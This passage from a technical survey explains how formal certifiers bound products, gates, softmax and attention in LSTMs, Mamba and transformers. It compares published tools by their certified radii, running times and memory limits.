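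PROVER was also the first certifier to handle realistic LSTM speech classifiers. On a network with two layers of 50 units, trained to recognise 35 spoken words, it certified 75% of the correctly classified recordings at a perturbation of −110 decibels relative to the loudest sample, and 46% at −100 decibels. A perturbation of −100 decibels is one part in 100,000, which is smaller than the rounding step of ordinary 16-bit audio, so the result extended the range of applications more than it showed robustness to audible noise.

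*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) tracks dependence between signals with zonotopes instead of a backward pass. A zonotope represents each signal as a centre value plus a weighted sum of shared error terms, each between −1 and 1. When two signals depend on the same error term, their contributions can cancel, as coefficients do in a backward pass. At each non-linear operation, the method needs parallel lower and upper planes, and the distance between them becomes a new error term. This restricts the choice of planes, but Du and colleagues worked out formulas for them case by case, so Cert-RNN runs no optimisation for each product. For one LSTM with 32 units, it took 2.66 minutes on average, compared with 46.78 for POPQORN. Its main gain in precision, certified radii 1.86 times as large as POPQORN's, is for a plain recurrent network, which has no gates.

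*RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) keeps two zonotopes for each set of signals. One tracks the relations between signals and the other narrows their ranges, and the certifier takes the tighter lower and upper bounds from the two. This certified up to 2.18 times as many inputs as a single zonotope, with the same time complexity. Zhang, Du and colleagues presented it as the first certified defence against attacks that change every item in the sequence at once, although PROVER had already certified LSTMs under such perturbations in 2020.

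General-purpose tools bound gates step by step. In α,β-CROWN, as Shi and colleagues described it in 2024, the sigmoid and the multiplication in an LSTM are separate nodes of the computation graph, each with its own relaxation. The tool can therefore certify a new architecture without anyone deriving planes for each new combination of operations. The drawback is the extra activation error, which was about a tenth in the sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) example, though tuning and splitting can remove some of it.

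Both strategies apply to gated feed-forward layers. A GLU computes a·sigmoid(z), the same function as the LSTM's sigmoid(x)·y, so POPQORN's and PROVER's planes would work without change. SwiGLU's a·SiLU(z) is linear in a when z is fixed, so the largest violation of any candidate plane lies on an edge where a is at its minimum or maximum. PROVER's correction step would only need to search those two edges. These conclusions follow from the mathematics and are not reported results. The LSTM certifiers above were built for recurrent networks, and Shi and colleagues list LSTMs and vision transformers among their test networks, but no GLU or SwiGLU.

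### Each time step adds depth

To certify a recurrent network on a sequence, these methods unroll it into a feed-forward network with one copy of the cell per step, all sharing the same weights. In an LSTM, a change to the first item passes through at least two products at every step, one that writes the memory and one that produces the output, so a 14-step LSTM is at least 28 products deep. The certifier has to relax each copy separately because the signals' ranges change from step to step.

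The computation also grows with sequence length. Finding the intermediate bounds at step t requires backward passes across t copies of the cell, so a sequence of T steps requires 1 + 2 + … + T cell crossings. That is 105 for 14 steps and about 500,000 for 1,000 steps.

In Ko and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits, the certified radius shrank as the number of steps grew. The table gives average radii for networks with 32 units, next to the average size of the smallest perturbation an attack found.

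| Steps | Plain recurrent network, certified | Attack | LSTM, certified | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 0.0202 | 0.255 |
| 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 0.0165 | 0.264 |
| 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 0.0099 | 0.315 |

The ratio of the attack radius to the certified radius grows from 13 at 4 steps to 32 at 14 steps for the LSTM, and from 13 to 35 for the plain recurrent network, whose only non-linear operation is tanh. Gates did not make certification harder than tanh did here, and the number of steps mattered far more. The radii were small, and at small radii the gap between the bounds on a smooth curve, like the gap for a product, grows with the square of the input interval's width.

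PROVER's results also suggest that more steps make certification harder. Ryou and colleagues split each 784-pixel image into 4 or 7 pieces, one per step, and perturbed every pixel by up to 0.01 in both cases. With tuned mixtures, PROVER certified 91% of the images at 4 steps and 63% at 7. Quadrupling the number of units at 4 steps did not lower the rate. Stacking three LSTM layers did not lower it with tuned mixtures either, but lowered it from 89% to 65% with single planes.

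Depth also affects how to interpret certified radii. Ko and colleagues found a smaller radius when they perturbed an early pen stroke than a late one, and took this to mean that early strokes matter more to the shape of the digit. Ryou and colleagues found the same pattern but attributed it to relaxation error, which accumulates over more steps when the perturbation comes earlier. Certified radii alone can't show which explanation is right, because a small radius can come from a sensitive network or from a loose bound.

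Unrolling also covers only a fixed number of steps, so a proof for 14 steps doesn't cover the fifteenth. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoided unrolling by looking for an invariant, a condition on the state that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Checking an invariant takes only one copy of the cell, and their prototype was orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods. The approach works only if the program finds a suitable invariant. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, proved that the general problem over unlimited time is undecidable, so no algorithm can settle every case. Their method combines invariants with bound propagation for piecewise-linear networks, and they tested it on plain recurrent networks. A product of two varying signals is not piecewise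 linear, so an LSTM or Mamba would first need an approximation.

### A bound for Mamba that holds at every length

Sequence length matters even more for state-space models, because their appeal is that they can process very long sequences with little compute. They are also easy to attack. Qi and colleagues trained a Mamba classifier on small colour images, read as sequences of 1,024 pixels. It classified 73% of the test images correctly, but only 0.4% under a strong attack that could change each colour value by up to 0.031, so no sound certifier could prove more than 0.4% of the images robust at that radius. Qi and colleagues also warned that when the coefficients depend on the input, as in Mamba, errors may explode along the sequence.

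Mamba's update gives some reason to expect otherwise. Since A_t lies between 0 and 1, the new state is a weighted average of the old state and q_t. If the initial state and every q_t lie in [−1, 1], so does every later state.

A certifier can easily lose this fact. Suppose A_t lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Interval bounds put each of the two products in [−0.73, 0.73] and their sum in [−1.46, 1.46]. The next step starts from that wider range, and the bound climbs towards 2.7 over many steps. The even mix of McCormick planes also gives 1.46 after one step. A different choice of planes is exact:

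A_t·h_{t−1} ≥ −A_t + 0.27h_{t−1} + 0.27

(1 − A_t)·q_t ≥ −(1 − A_t) + 0.27q_t + 0.27

In the sum, the A_t terms cancel and the right-hand side is never below −1. A certifier that tunes its planes could therefore find the right bound, but it would have to tune them again at every step.

Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, build the weighted average into a proof by hand. They compare two runs of the update, one on the original sequence and one on a perturbed sequence, and bound the gap between their states. They assume that:

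1. Both runs start from the same state, which lies in [−M, M].
2. The perturbed run's value of q_t stays in [−M, M].
3. The two runs' values of q_t never differ by more than η.
4. The two runs' timescales never differ by more than a factor e^ρ.

The gap is then at most

E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1)

at every step, for a sequence of any length. With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, which allows timescales to differ by about 10%, E is 0.21.

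To prove this, write Ã_t, h̃_t and q̃_t for the perturbed run's values and d_t for the gap h_t − h̃_t. Subtracting one update from the other gives

d_t = A_t·d_{t−1} + (1 − A_t)(q_t − q̃_t) + (A_t − Ã_t)(h̃_{t−1} − q̃_t).

The last term is the dangerous one, since it could add a new error at each step. But when the timescales differ by at most a factor e^ρ, the change in A_t is at most (e^ρ − 1)(1 − A_t). The factor h̃_{t−1} − q̃_t is at most 2M in size. The last two terms together are therefore at most (1 − A_t)·E, and

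|d_t| ≤ A_t·|d_{t−1}| + (1 − A_t)·E.

The right-hand side is again a weighted average, now of the previous gap and E. The gap starts at zero, so it never exceeds E. A step that adds little new error also has little effect on the old gap, because both depend on 1 − A_t. This balance holds even when the timescale is close to zero.

The proof never relaxes A_t·h_{t−1} and (1 − A_t)·q_t separately, so no relaxation gap builds up from step to step. An earlier bound, by Cao and colleagues, used the difference between timescales instead of their ratio. The resulting error does not shrink with 1 − A_t, and the bound grows linearly with sequence length unless the timescale has a positive minimum. On a small trained model without a useful minimum, Humphries and Midgley found that a bound of the earlier kind was about 20,000 times looser than theirs at 5,000 steps. They also constructed runs showing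 that, for small changes, their constant is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible.

The theorem covers only one state number. A Mamba block also computes B_t·u_t and C_t·h_t and applies the SiLU gate. To bound a whole block, Humphries and Midgley chain the theorem with bounds on these other operations that hold for every possible input. The resulting bound is sound but at least 300,000 times larger than any change their attacks produced. They traced the looseness through the block by comparing the bounds with the effect of random perturbations. The final gate and the output layer after it, both outside the recurrence, contributed the largest factor, about 100 to 150. The recurrence contributed 18 to 39.

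When they instead bounded the block around one particular input, using the values its signals actually take, the bound was at most 12.7 times what the attacks found, for perturbations up to 0.0001. Much of the looseness therefore comes from covering all inputs, which means allowing every factor its full range. Certifiers usually work around one input, so this figure is more relevant, although the perturbations were tiny and the bound covers only one block. It limits how far the block's output can move, and proving that a prediction stays the same would also require bounds for the later layers. The theorem extends to the slightly different update in Mamba's released code if the timescale has an upper limit. It does not cover Mamba-3, whose update is no longer a weighted average because its state consists of complex numbers.

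## How do certifiers bound attention?

A gate multiplies two varying signals once, while an attention layer does so twice, with a softmax in between. Most transformers then rescale the result with layer normalisation, which contains another product. A certifier has to relax all these operations.

### One layer, operation by operation

The input to the layer is a list of n tokens, which are words or word pieces in a language model and small patches of the picture in an image classifier. The network represents each token as a vector. An attention head multiplies token i's vector by three trained matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. These steps are linear and add no error. The head then computes:

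1. the scores s_ij = q_i·k_j/√d, where d is the number of entries in a query;
2. the weights a_ij = e^(s_ij)/(e^(s_i1) + … + e^(s_in)), which are the softmax of token i's scores;
3. the output y_i = a_i1·v_1 + … + a_in·v_n.

Each score is a sum of d products. A certifier that bounds each product with its own planes loses the relations between the entries, and it loses more when it records each score as a separate interval. All of token i's scores use the same query, so they often move together, and adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. Suppose that token i has only two scores, which are always equal and vary between −1 and 1. Both weights are then always 0.5, but the separate intervals allow the scores to differ by up to 2, and so allow either weight to be anywhere from 0.119 to 0.881.

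For the softmax, the certifier has to relax an exponential and a division. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the numerator gives the first weight in a convenient form:

a_1 = 1/(1 + e^(s_2 − s_1) + … + e^(s_n − s_1)).

The only curves left are exponentials and a reciprocal. Both bend upwards, so the chord between the ends of the range lies above the curve and any tangent lies below it. The next step divides by the sum of the exponentials, so their tangents must stay at or above zero over the whole range, which rules out some of the tangents that would fit best.

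A certifier that bounds the weights one by one also loses the fact that they sum to 1. Suppose that the two keys with the score intervals above have fixed values of 5 and 6. The output is the weighted average 5a_1 + 6a_2, which lies between 5.12 and 5.88 over those intervals. Interval bounds give [1.31, 9.69], because they allow both weights to be 0.119 at once, or both to be 0.881. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2023) assembled the best linear softmax bounds from earlier work. On this example those bounds give [2.06, 10.12], which is only slightly narrower. If the certifier substitutes 1 − a_1 for a_2, the output becomes 6 − a_1, and even interval bounds give the exact range. The constraint that the weights sum to 1 matters most when the values are large compared with the differences between them.

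The last step multiplies weights by values, and both depend on the input. Each token supplies its own key and value, so a change that raises a token's score may also lower its value. The McCormick planes are computed only from the ranges of the two factors, so they allow the highest weight to occur with the highest value, even if no input produces both.

The layer adds y_i to the token's own vector, which is a linear step, and most transformers then apply layer normalisation. This subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a trained scale and shift. The certifier has to relax the square, the root, the reciprocal and the product of each entry with that reciprocal. These relaxations lose the dependence between the numerator and the denominator, which are computed from the same entries.

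The vector (t, −t), with t between 1 and 3, has spread t, so it always normalises to (1, −1). Interval arithmetic divides [1, 3] by [1, 3] and puts the first entry in [0.33, 3]. Even if the certifier computes the square and the root exactly, the best combination of McCormick planes still gives [0.82, 1.67] for that entry.

### The first certifiers for transformers

Shi and colleagues built the first certifier for transformers in 2020. It covers perturbations that move the vectors of one or more chosen words within balls of radius ε while the other words stay fixed. It bounds every product with one fixed McCormick plane above and one below, because POPQORN's gradient search would have been too slow for attention. For a division x/y, it bounds 1/y and then the product of x and 1/y. This adds one product for every attention weight, which the rewritten softmax above avoids.

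Attention also makes every token's output depend on every token's input. Between attention layers, a transformer processes each token separately, so a backward pass that starts from one token needs coefficients only for that token. Once the pass crosses an attention layer, it needs coefficients for all n tokens through all the earlier layers.

Shi and colleagues avoided this computation by working forwards inside attention. For each entry of the queries, keys and values, their program keeps a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound in terms of the perturbed input. It propagates these bounds through the products and the softmax to get linear bounds on the attention output. A backward pass from a later layer stops at that output and substitutes the forward bounds, which reduces the computation in the backward pass by a factor proportional to n.

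Combining forward and backward bounds loses some cancellation. An attention weight a_ij multiplies every entry of the value v_j. If a later layer subtracts one entry of the output from another, a full backward pass collects all the contributions of a_ij before relaxing what is left, whereas the forward bounds have already relaxed a_ij separately for each entry. Shi and colleagues still found the combined bounds comparably tight to full backward bounds, and much tighter than interval bounds.

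A year later, *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) introduced DeepT, which uses zonotopes, as Cert-RNN does for LSTMs. The error terms in a classical zonotope vary independently, which suits perturbation sets where each coordinate moves independently, but perturbation sets for word vectors are often Euclidean balls. Covering a Euclidean ball of radius ρ in 256 dimensions with a box lets the sum of the entries move by up to 256ρ, although it moves by at most 16ρ within the ball. DeepT's multi-norm zonotope adds error terms with a limit on their joint size, so it can represent the ball exactly.

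Zonotopes also let the certifier expand a whole dot product before bounding it. The linear parts of all d products add up without error, which leaves products of pairs of error terms. The certifier sums the coefficients of these pairs over the d entries, so some cancel, and then replaces the remainder with one new error term. Unlike Shi and colleagues' method, DeepT also enforces the condition that the attention weights sum to 1.

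Bonaert and colleagues reported that DeepT's average certified radii were 28 times larger than those of the best earlier method. They also certified long texts against the replacement of every word by any of its synonyms. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word has about 95 trillion versions. On the sequences they studied, checking every version one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer than using DeepT.

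Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, disagree about precision. They credit DeepT with a notable gain in efficiency but write that its results are no better than those of Shi and colleagues' backward propagation. The conflicting claims probably concern different variants of the 2020 method, since a full backward pass is slower but gives tighter bounds than the version with forward bounds inside attention.

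### Tuning the planes on the products

The fixed plane was the easiest part of the 2020 method to improve, since the other plane on the same side is tighter over half of the box. BuFFeT, the tool that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, starts from the higher of the two lower planes at each point:

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

The whole expression remains a valid lower bound if the certifier replaces the ReLU with a lower line αz, for any α between 0 and 1. This gives (1 − α)L₁ + α·L₂, the weighted mix of McCormick planes. The 2020 method is the case α = 0. The ReLU form therefore adds no new planes, but it lets certifiers apply methods for choosing ReLU slopes to products.

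Liu and colleagues tested two of these methods. r-BuFFeT uses CROWN's area rule, which sets α to 0 or 1 according to which end of the ReLU's input range is further from zero. o-BuFFeT tunes every α by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does, and stops once the bound is positive.

The area rule is poorly suited to products. In Liu and colleagues' formulas, the ReLU's input range runs from −A to A, where A is the area of the box, so the two ends always tie in magnitude. Shi and colleagues noticed this tie in another form in 2020. Any gain from r-BuFFeT must come from something else, such as ranges tighter than the formulas give or the way the program breaks ties.

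The tests covered ten sentiment classifiers, five for each of two datasets, with 140 tasks per model. Eight were standard transformers with 1, 2, 3 or 6 layers, 8 heads and a width of 512. The other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact language model with 4 layers, 12 heads and a width of 312. In each task, one word's vector could move within a ball, and the program searched for the largest radius it could certify. The table gives the average time per task on one dataset, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

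| Model | Fixed plane | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| TinyBERT, 4 layers | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |

With one layer, all three methods certified similar radii on this dataset. With six layers, r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times the baseline's, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest gain was about 2.7 times. r-BuFFeT did worse than the fixed plane on a few tasks, and o-BuFFeT did worse on one.

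All these comparisons use the fixed plane of 2020 as the baseline. α,β-CROWN already tunes the same mix for each product, so the gains measure the benefit of tuning over no tuning and provide little evidence about whether BuFFeT improves on the strongest general tool. Liu and colleagues also point out that a ball around a word's vector may contain few other real words, so a larger certified radius does not necessarily mean more protection against synonyms.

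Huang and colleagues tune the planes in two ways. One, called PBverifierI, interpolates between the two planes on each side, which again gives the weighted mix. The other, PBverifierT, starts from a curved lower bound,

xy + (r_y/2r_x)·dx² + (r_x/2r_y)·dy² − r_x·r_y,

where r_x and r_y are the half-widths of the two ranges and dx and dy are the distances from their midpoints. This surface bends upwards, so every plane tangent to it is also a valid lower bound on xy, and the certifier tunes the point of contact. The surface has an average gap of two thirds of r_x·r_y, against r_x·r_y for any mix of the planes.

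That advantage disappears when the certifier takes a tangent. For every valid plane, some mix of the McCormick planes is at least as high everywhere on the box, so a tangent can do better only if the optimiser tunes the mix badly. In the experiments, interpolation gave a larger average radius than tangents in all 18 combinations of dataset, depth and type of ball.

Huang and colleagues tested classifiers with one to three layers, 4 heads and a width of 256. With three layers, interpolation raised the average certified radius by about 9% on Yelp reviews and by 3% on the Stanford dataset. BuFFeT's gain of 3.6 times is hard to compare with these because it is the largest on any task and comes from six-layer models. Checking one radius on a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds with interpolation, compared with up to 21 seconds with the fixed plane, and finding the largest radius took about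 15 checks.

Gains grow with depth because a tighter bound on one product narrows the ranges for all later ones. In a three-layer network, Huang and colleagues found that their method computed narrower ranges for the dot products than the baseline did, and that the advantage increased from layer to layer. However, neither tool changes the softmax relaxation or overcomes the limit of the four planes.

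### Tighter bounds on the softmax

Linear bounds on the softmax lose accuracy twice, once at the exponentials and again at the reciprocal. Wei and colleagues replaced some of the lines with curves. One pair of bounds keeps the steps of exponential, sum and reciprocal, but uses the curves themselves wherever they already bend the right way. Another pair works with the logarithm of the weight:

log a_1 = −log(1 + e^(s_2 − s_1) + … + e^(s_n − s_1)).

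The right-hand side is concave, so it serves as its own upper bound. The certifier then only has to undo the logarithm, and it bounds the exponential from above with its chord over the range of log a_1.

The table compares the methods on the two-key example, where the score difference lies in [−2, 2]. It gives each method's bounds on a weight at the point where the scores are equal and the true weight is 0.5.

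| Bound | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential and reciprocal curves | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Logarithm | 0.324 | 0.665 |

At this point the linear upper bound is worse than the interval bound. Wei and colleagues proved that the curved bounds are never looser than the linear ones, and that the logarithmic upper bound is at least as tight as the other curved upper bound. In their numerical tests, the logarithmic bound's average gap was about half the other's. For the lower bound, the logarithmic form is provably better with two keys and usually better with more.

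The backward pass can only propagate linear bounds, so a certifier that uses curved bounds must either pass the whole problem to a convex solver, which is slower, or replace the curves with their tangents, which loses some of the added tightness. With curved bounds, each score is still assumed to vary independently within its own interval, and the bounds on the products before and after the softmax don't get any tighter.

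When a backward pass reaches the softmax, it needs a lower bound on c_1·a_1 + … + c_n·a_n, where a_1, …, a_n are the attention weights and c_1, …, c_n are coefficients. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact minimum of this sum for fixed coefficients when each score lies in its own interval, instead of bounding each weight separately. Raising one score pulls the weighted average towards that key's coefficient, so with the other scores fixed, the minimum is always at one end of the interval. At the overall minimum, keys with coefficients below the average have their highest scores and keys with coefficients above it have their lowest. The program can therefore sort the coefficients and try n + 1 cut-off points instead of 2^n combinations.

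With the coefficients 5 and 6 and both scores in [−1, 1], there are three candidates. Raising neither score or both from −1 to 1 gives 5.5, and raising only the score of the key with coefficient 5 gives 5.12. The minimum, 5.12, is exact. The program minimises over actual softmax outputs, so no separate rule for the sum of the weights is necessary.

Rezazadeh and Davoodi also proved that no sound method can compute a better bound from the score intervals and the coefficients alone. But in a self-attention layer the coefficients come from the values, which vary with the input, so the certifier replaces each coefficient with its lowest possible value. This is sound because attention weights are never negative, but it loses the relation between a token's score and its value. The certifier also treats the scores as independent of one another and minimises over each token's output separately, even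 though there may be no single input that reaches all those minima.

One test used small attention classifiers that tell apart two handwritten digits, with images split into 16 patches and each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.03. The exact softmax step raised the share of correctly classified images that the program could certify from 20.3% to 77.8%. With ten digits and pixel changes of up to 0.02, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

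The most realistic test used one full transformer block, with 4 heads, a width of 32 and a feed-forward layer of 64 neurons, on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each rival class, the program computed both the plain CROWN bound and the new one and kept the better. At ε = 0.02 it certified 14.0% of all test images, while CROWN alone certified 5.6%. The network classified 70.8% correctly, so most images were classified correctly but not certified. At ε = 0.03 the program certified 5.8%, while CROWN alone certified 0%.

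The sorting step takes almost no time, about 0.02% of the total in a similar block trained on handwritten digits. The combined method still took 1.13 seconds per image, compared with 0.11 for CROWN, because it needs extra bounds on the scores, the values and the later layers.

On smaller attention blocks, the new method took less than 0.1 seconds and α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds. On a block with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified 41.0% of the images at ε = 0.03 and the new method certified 33.7%, but at ε = 0.05 α-CROWN certified 6.7% and the new method 16.3%. α-CROWN tunes its slopes over the whole network, which can help more than solving one step exactly.

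Once the softmax step is exact, other errors dominate. Rezazadeh and Davoodi measured each source of error on problems tiny enough to allow it. For one attention row, the remaining gap was 0.205, with 0.157 coming from loose bounds on the values and 0.048 from the independent score intervals. When a ReLU layer followed the attention, the ReLU relaxation alone contributed 0.625.

### Bounding weights and values together

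Ataei proved that any method that uses only the score intervals and value ranges must lose precision when combining weights with values. The proof uses a head with two keys, where moving one token along a line raises its score and lowers its value. The true worst case combines the token's highest value with its lowest weight. A method that uses only the ranges must allow the highest value together with the highest weight, because one input can reach both in another head with the same ranges.

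This error and the distance the output can move are both proportional to the perturbation radius, so the bound overestimates the output's movement by a fixed fraction, however small the perturbation is. Vertex-Softmax has the same limitation when it replaces the values with their extremes.

Ataei's joint relaxation removes this error by putting the movements of the tokens and the attention weights into one moment matrix, which can then relate each weight to the movement of its own token. The relaxation represents each weight by its logarithm t_j and requires the following:

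1. a_j ≥ e^(t_j), which a type of convex constraint called an exponential cone expresses exactly;
2. a_j is no higher than the chord of the exponential over the range of t_j;
3. the weights sum to 1.

The remaining error comes from the gap between the chord and the exponential, the joint movement of the query and the keys, and the joint movement of each weight and its value. Ataei proved that all three shrink with the square of the perturbation radius. Halving the radius halves how far the output can move but cuts the bound on the error to about a quarter, so the certificate becomes nearly exact for small perturbations. Another example shows that this quadratic rate cannot be improved for this relaxation.

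The chord gap raises the bound only through keys whose values exceed the average output, since extra weight on a low-value key pulls the output down. This helps on trained heads, where most of the gap is on keys with small weights and low values. The relaxation becomes loose when the scores can move by about one unit and several keys could receive much of the weight. In this regime, Ataei's hardness result also rules out an efficient method that is accurate on every head.

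Solving the joint relaxation can take minutes for a single head, even after Ataei shrinks the problem. A head in GPT-2 small uses each 768-entry token only through a query, a key and a value of 64 entries each. The program can therefore work with 192 coordinates without changing the answer, which makes the matrix about 16 times smaller. Ataei also gives a faster certificate that sorts the keys by their highest values and moves as much weight as the score intervals allow towards those with the highest. It handles a million keys in 1.4 seconds once the score intervals are known, but its error is proportional to the radius.

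Solvers for such problems return approximate answers, which can be unsound. In 230 of 60,154 problems from a preliminary run on artificial heads, the solver's result was below a value that the relaxation could reach. Ataei therefore uses the solver's output to compute a separate bound, which explicitly allows for rounding and stays valid even when the output is inexact.

The GPT-2 results bound single heads and do not certify any prediction of the whole model. The perturbations apply to the tokens after layer normalisation, so the proofs leave out that operation. Ataei's theory predicts that some of the largest losses from separate relaxation occur there. The 2026 tests of the other tools mostly avoid layer normalisation as well. BuFFeT's standard models use a simplified normalisation that does not compute the variance, and Rezazadeh and Davoodi's blocks have no layer normalisation.

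## What limits the size of network that can be certified?

The largest transformers tested so far have six layers, and the bounds on GPT-2 small cover one attention head at a time. Certifiers are limited to about this size because relaxation errors grow through later layers, attention contains very many products, and the backward pass needs more memory than a GPU has.

### How errors grow from layer to layer

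Suppose every layer of a network computes x(2 − x), a gate that multiplies a signal by 2 minus the same signal. Since x(2 − x) = 1 − (x − 1)², each layer squares the signal's distance from 1, and no output exceeds 1. If the input lies in [0.9, 1.1], the true range shrinks to [0.99, 1] after one layer and [0.9999, 1] after two.

Interval bounds ignore the dependence between x and 2 − x. Suppose each layer of a network multiplies its input x by 2 − x. If x lies in [0.9, 1.1], so does 2 − x, and the product gets the range [0.81, 1.21], which is twice as wide as the input range. The width doubles again at each of the next three layers, from 0.4 to 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. The range for 2 − x then includes negative numbers and the width grows faster, reaching 10.3 after five layers and 65.7 after six.

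Linear bounds are much tighter. In the even mix of McCormick planes, the linear terms cancel because one factor rises exactly as fast as the other falls. This leaves only the term dx·dy, which the planes bound between −0.01 and 0.01.

| Layers | True range | Linear bounds | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.9, 1.1] |
| 1 | [0.99, 1] | [0.99, 1.01] | [0.81, 1.21] |
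| 2 | [0.9999, 1] | [0.9999, 1.0001] | [0.64, 1.44] |

The upper linear bound is still too high, since dx·dy equals −dx² and can't be positive. No other mix of the planes lowers it, because every mix has the same value at x = 1.

An input range of 1 ± r gives linear bounds of 1 ± r² after one layer, 1 ± r⁴ after two, and so on. The error therefore shrinks with depth if r is below 1 and grows if r is above 1. Starting from [0, 2], where r = 1, the linear bounds stay at [0, 2] at every layer, although the true range is [0, 1] from the first layer on.

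The output is below 1.5 for every input at every depth. After five layers, the certifier's upper bound is 1.03 at radius r = 0.9, 2 at r = 1, and about 22 at r = 1.1. It easily proves the 1.5 limit at r = 0.9, but at r = 1.1, a radius only 22% larger, its bound is vacuous, meaning sound but too wide to be useful.

In most networks the linear terms don't cancel, so the ranges grow even when the products are exact. Roughly, each layer turns a half-width r into a·r + b·r², where a comes from the linear terms and b from the products' relaxation gaps. While r is small, the first term dominates and each layer multiplies the width by about a. Once r is larger than a/b, the second term dominates and the width roughly squares at every layer.

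With a = 2 and b = 1, a starting half-width of 0.001 becomes 0.29 after eight layers, 1.8 after ten, 59 after twelve and 3,600 after thirteen. Because the width grows this fast, a certifier can work well up to a certain depth or radius and prove nothing slightly beyond it. Adding one layer while keeping the same final width requires halving the starting radius.

ReLU networks degrade more gradually, because the gap at a ReLU grows only in proportion to the width of its input interval, but they still degrade. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that bound propagation usually becomes less effective as the perturbation radius grows, even with branch and bound, because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly and the relaxations loosen.

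In 2020, Shi and colleagues measured the effect of depth by certifying transformer sentiment classifiers with one, two and three layers. They let one word's vector move within a Euclidean ball. For comparison, they tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the prediction. The table gives averages over ten Yelp reviews.

| Layers | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the prediction |
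|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

Adding a second layer reduced the radius certified with interval bounds by a factor of about 1,400, and adding a third reduced it by a further factor of 300. With linear bounds, the radius shrank by a factor of 3 and then 2. The distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changed, so there is no sign that the deeper models were more fragile. However, that distance is only an upper limit on the true radius, because a ball around a word contains many points that are not words. Shi and colleagues left out large pre-trained models such as BERT because they considered these too hard to bound tightly with the methods of the time.

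### How many products there are

An attention layer compares every token with every other token, so with n tokens of width w it computes n²·w products of query and key entries, however many heads share that width. Multiplying the attention weights by the values takes another n²·w products. With 128 tokens and 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, the width is 768, and the layer computes about 12.6 million products of each kind.

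A gated feed-forward layer processes each token separately, so the number of products grows only in proportion to n. The table assumes 2,048 gates per token, a common size for a model of width 768.

| Tokens | Query-key products | Weight-value products | Gate products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 12.6 million | 12.6 million | 0.26 million |
| 256 | 50 million | 50 million | 0.52 million |
| 1,024 | 805 million | 805 million | 2.1 million |

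In a language model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, attention has about half as many products. Even so, at 128 tokens it has almost 50 times as many products as the gates. The models Shi and colleagues certified were far smaller. They had a width of 256 and took at most 32 tokens in these tests, so each layer had at most 262,144 query-key products.

Adding products does not always increase the error. Each score is a sum of 64 products, however long the text is. A longer text does add terms to the weighted sum of the values, but the weights still sum to 1, so each weight and its range tend to shrink as the number of tokens grows. The error in one output can therefore stay about the same. But a larger dimension per head adds products to every score, and if the ranges of the entries stay the same, the errors of those products add up. To keep a score's error constant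 with four times as many entries, the certifier would need ranges half as wide.

Longer sequences mainly add computation. The certifier can compute the planes for one product from a simple formula, but it first needs tight ranges for the factors. The layer above has 98,304 entries each of queries, keys and values, and 196,608 scores. In a ReLU network, the certifier can often skip this work for many neurons because fast interval bounds already show that they are stable. Products have no stable state, so tight planes require a good range for every factor that varies.

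Depth also multiplies the running time, because each new layer needs backward passes through all the earlier ones. On Yelp reviews, Liu and colleagues measured an average of 0.08 seconds per task for the fixed-plane method on a one-layer transformer and 8.05 seconds on a six-layer one.

### What the backward pass has to store

To bound a single number, the backward pass stores one coefficient for every value in the layer it has reached. A certifier usually bounds many numbers at once and stacks their coefficients into a matrix, with one row for each number and one column for each value. The last pass of a classifier needs only one row for each rival class, but the intermediate bounds need a row for every neuron whose range the certifier tightens.

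For the attention layer above, the token vectors contain 128 × 768 = 98,304 values. If every token can vary, bounding all the query entries takes a matrix with 98,304 rows and 98,304 columns, or 9.7 billion coefficients. At four bytes each, these take 39 GB. There are twice as many scores as query entries, so the matrix for the scores takes 77 GB. The lower and upper bounds each need their own matrix, for a total of 155 GB. According to Ladner and colleagues, the largest graphics processor available at VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 GB of memory, and ten of the 13 tools ran on it.

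The certifier can process the rows in batches to save memory. If it bounds 1,000 scores at a time, the two matrices take about 0.8 GB, but it needs 197 passes through all the earlier layers, so the limit becomes running time instead of memory.

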